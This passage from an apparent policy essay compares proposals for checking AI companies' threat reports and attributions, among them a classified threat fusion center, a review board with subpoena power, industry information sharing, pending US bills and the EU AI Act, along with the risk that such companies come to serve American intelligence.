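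The state wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, repayment of any money OpenAI improperly obtained, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count many more if it treated each misled customer as a separate violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more than the penalties.

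This case meets all of Grant and Keohane's conditions for accountability. California is applying existing standards, and it can demand information and ask a court for sanctions. A similar case over a mistaken threat report would be harder to bring. Hugging Face had its own records and a clear complaint, but a wrongly accused foreign contractor may never see the evidence against it. California could perhaps use its consumer law against a company that knowingly invented a threat to sell its products, but that law probably wouldn't cover an honest mistake about who ran an operation.

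### A classified centre for sharing threats

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where American agencies and AI companies would exchange classified information. The center would start with biological threats, which have fewer established channels than hacking, and add other subjects later. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, previously directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction.

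Companies would report suspicious patterns, dangerous prompts and answers, and signs of foreign misuse to agencies. Agencies would explain what real attackers were trying to do, so that companies could design better classifiers. The exchange could also improve attribution. For example, if an agency knew who controlled the private network that GTG-1002 used, it could warn Anthropic before the company published a mistaken attribution.

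Under Hersman's proposal, regulators and police could not use shared threat data to punish anyone, and companies that took part in good faith would get some protection from lawsuits. The center would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law at home. Companies would withhold logs that identify users. Both sides would share control of the center, which would combine anonymised data internally so that competitors did not have to exchange it directly.

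The limit on user data would protect privacy but prevent the center from checking many attributions. Companies would have to remove the email addresses, phone numbers and payment records that help tie an account to a ministry. Officials could see that someone had asked for help with a pathogen, but would usually have to trust the company's word on who had asked.

Export controls are another obstacle, because a company that finds that its model can help with a weapon may break the law by describing the finding to the wrong person. Saying nothing is often safer. Hersman thinks the center could establish who may receive such information, though Congress might have to change the law. Only US citizens would get security clearances, which would exclude many of the companies' researchers.

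### A review board with subpoenas

*Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) proposes an AI Security Review Board that would investigate serious incidents and publish its findings. Egan and Nie, who work at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, base the idea on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022.

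The earlier board brought together officials and people from private companies. It investigated how Chinese hackers got into American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, and blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". Microsoft accepted responsibility and said it was adopting all 16 of the recommendations. But the board had part-time members, little money and no subpoena power, and the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025.

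Egan and Nie would give the new board full-time staff, its own budget, subpoena power and members from civil society, and would have it begin with cyberattacks. Such a board could have tested each part of Anthropic's claim about GTG-1002 by asking the victims what the hackers took, recalculating Claude's share of the work from the logs and examining the evidence against China. It could then have published a judgement without revealing every source.

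Egan and Nie treat China's responsibility for that campaign as established, and they want the board mainly to find out how attackers use AI. The board might therefore check the model's role carefully but accept the company's word about who was responsible. To prevent this, its mandate would have to include attribution explicitly. The board would also need protection from the government that appointed it, since officials abolished the last one soon after it had proved useful.

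### Sharing among the companies

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets its members share information about threats without government involvement. In 2025, its members signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. Hersman considers the Forum useful for voluntary, unclassified sharing.

A second company can check a claim if it has independent data. An actor banned by Anthropic may have used the same email address with ChatGPT, which would give OpenAI its own evidence about the person. But the Forum can't make a member open its logs. Its founders would also all benefit from tighter limits on Chinese companies that copy their models, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence for an accusation of distillation than for one of hacking.

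Sharing findings can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly banned a consultant and the others copied the decision, the consultant might lose access to every leading model. To avoid this, companies could share the evidence and let each company decide for itself, but then they would have to share more of the consultant's data.

### Bills in Congress and rules in Europe

Three major bills pending in Congress would create a regulator for advanced AI in the US Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, though Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable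 for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Evaluators inside a company might notice that its safeguards had failed against a state operator. But the bills, as Transformer describes them, regulate what models can do, and a regulator could approve a model without reviewing the company's accusations against foreign users.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The reporting duty covers events such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. A developer would probably have to report a state hacker who used its model to shut down a hospital, but would not have to report a propaganda campaign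 with 222 followers.

| Proposal or law | Who sets standards | Who sees evidence | Who imposes penalties | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Government and companies jointly | Officials and company staff with clearances | Nobody | User records behind an attribution; the public report |
| AI Security Review Board | The law that creates it and the board itself | The board, by subpoena | Nobody, apart from bad publicity | Incidents it doesn't select; at first, propaganda and surveillance |
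| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Members, as far as each one shares | Nobody | Claims that suit all the members |
| Bills in Congress | Congress and a new regulator | The regulator | The regulator; courts, under the SAFE AI Act | Accuracy of accusations |
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers and the Commission | The Commission, on demand | The Commission | Accuracy of accusations; smaller incidents |

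Only the review board would be well placed to tell the public that a company had accused the wrong state. It could not punish the company, but telling the public may be enough. A threat of fines could lead companies to publish fewer cases or remove every name. A board that regularly confirmed or rejected companies' findings would affect how much people trusted later findings.

### An arm of American intelligence

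Closer ties with Washington could turn AI companies into an arm of American intelligence. Agencies could steer them towards certain countries by choosing which threats to brief them about. The companies might also learn to leave American operations alone without being told to, as some security firms did with "friendlies". They would be under more pressure than those firms, because the government showed in June that it could take their products off the market.

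Other countries would have good reason to worry about an American company that belonged to a classified center in Washington. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies because Chinese law can force them to cooperate with intelligence services. A government in Brazil or India could apply the same reasoning to the American company. It might then dismiss the company's accurate warning about a Russian operation as serving American interests.

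In Congress, concern about official pressure has mostly been about Americans' speech. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long-term renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law because he wants it to stop officials from pressing social networks to restrict what people post. His critics say he has confused the law with the agency that shares its initials, CISA, whose contacts with social networks angered him. But information sharing and pressure over speech overlap when companies investigate covert propaganda, because officials could use the same channel to send a tip about a fake account or a complaint about a real critic.

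Hersman proposes firewalls to protect the center from capture. They would keep it away from foreign intelligence collection, and companies would help govern it. She cites the National Counterterrorism Center as an example of oversight written into law. But most of the proposed center's work would be secret, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had breached the firewalls. Inspectors with security clearances could check, provided they didn't answer to the agencies they were inspecting.

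Supporters of closer ties can also argue that the companies already deal with the government, and that informal contacts are worse than formal ones. After the June order, Hersman described government and industry as making up the rules as they went along. A formal body would at least have a mandate, and companies could refuse requests that went beyond it. This is a convincing argument for written rules but a less convincing one for secrecy, because the government could publish most of those rules without publishing any intelligence.

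Involving other governments would somewhat reduce Washington's control. Hersman suggests links with Britain's AI Security Institute and perhaps later with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. She considers a fully joint body too complex and slow to negotiate. All four countries share intelligence closely with the United States, so they could catch an American error but might be reluctant to expose an American operation.

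The Fourth Amendment also gives officials a reason not to direct a company's searches too closely, because a court may then exclude the evidence from a trial. The amendment mainly protects people in the United States, so agencies could direct searches of foreigners abroad with much less legal risk.

None of the proposals guarantees that a company could publish a case against an American agency. Lawmakers could add a rule letting any participant publish findings from its own logs without the government's permission. A company would still have to withhold anything it learned in classified briefings, but it could describe what its own users had done.
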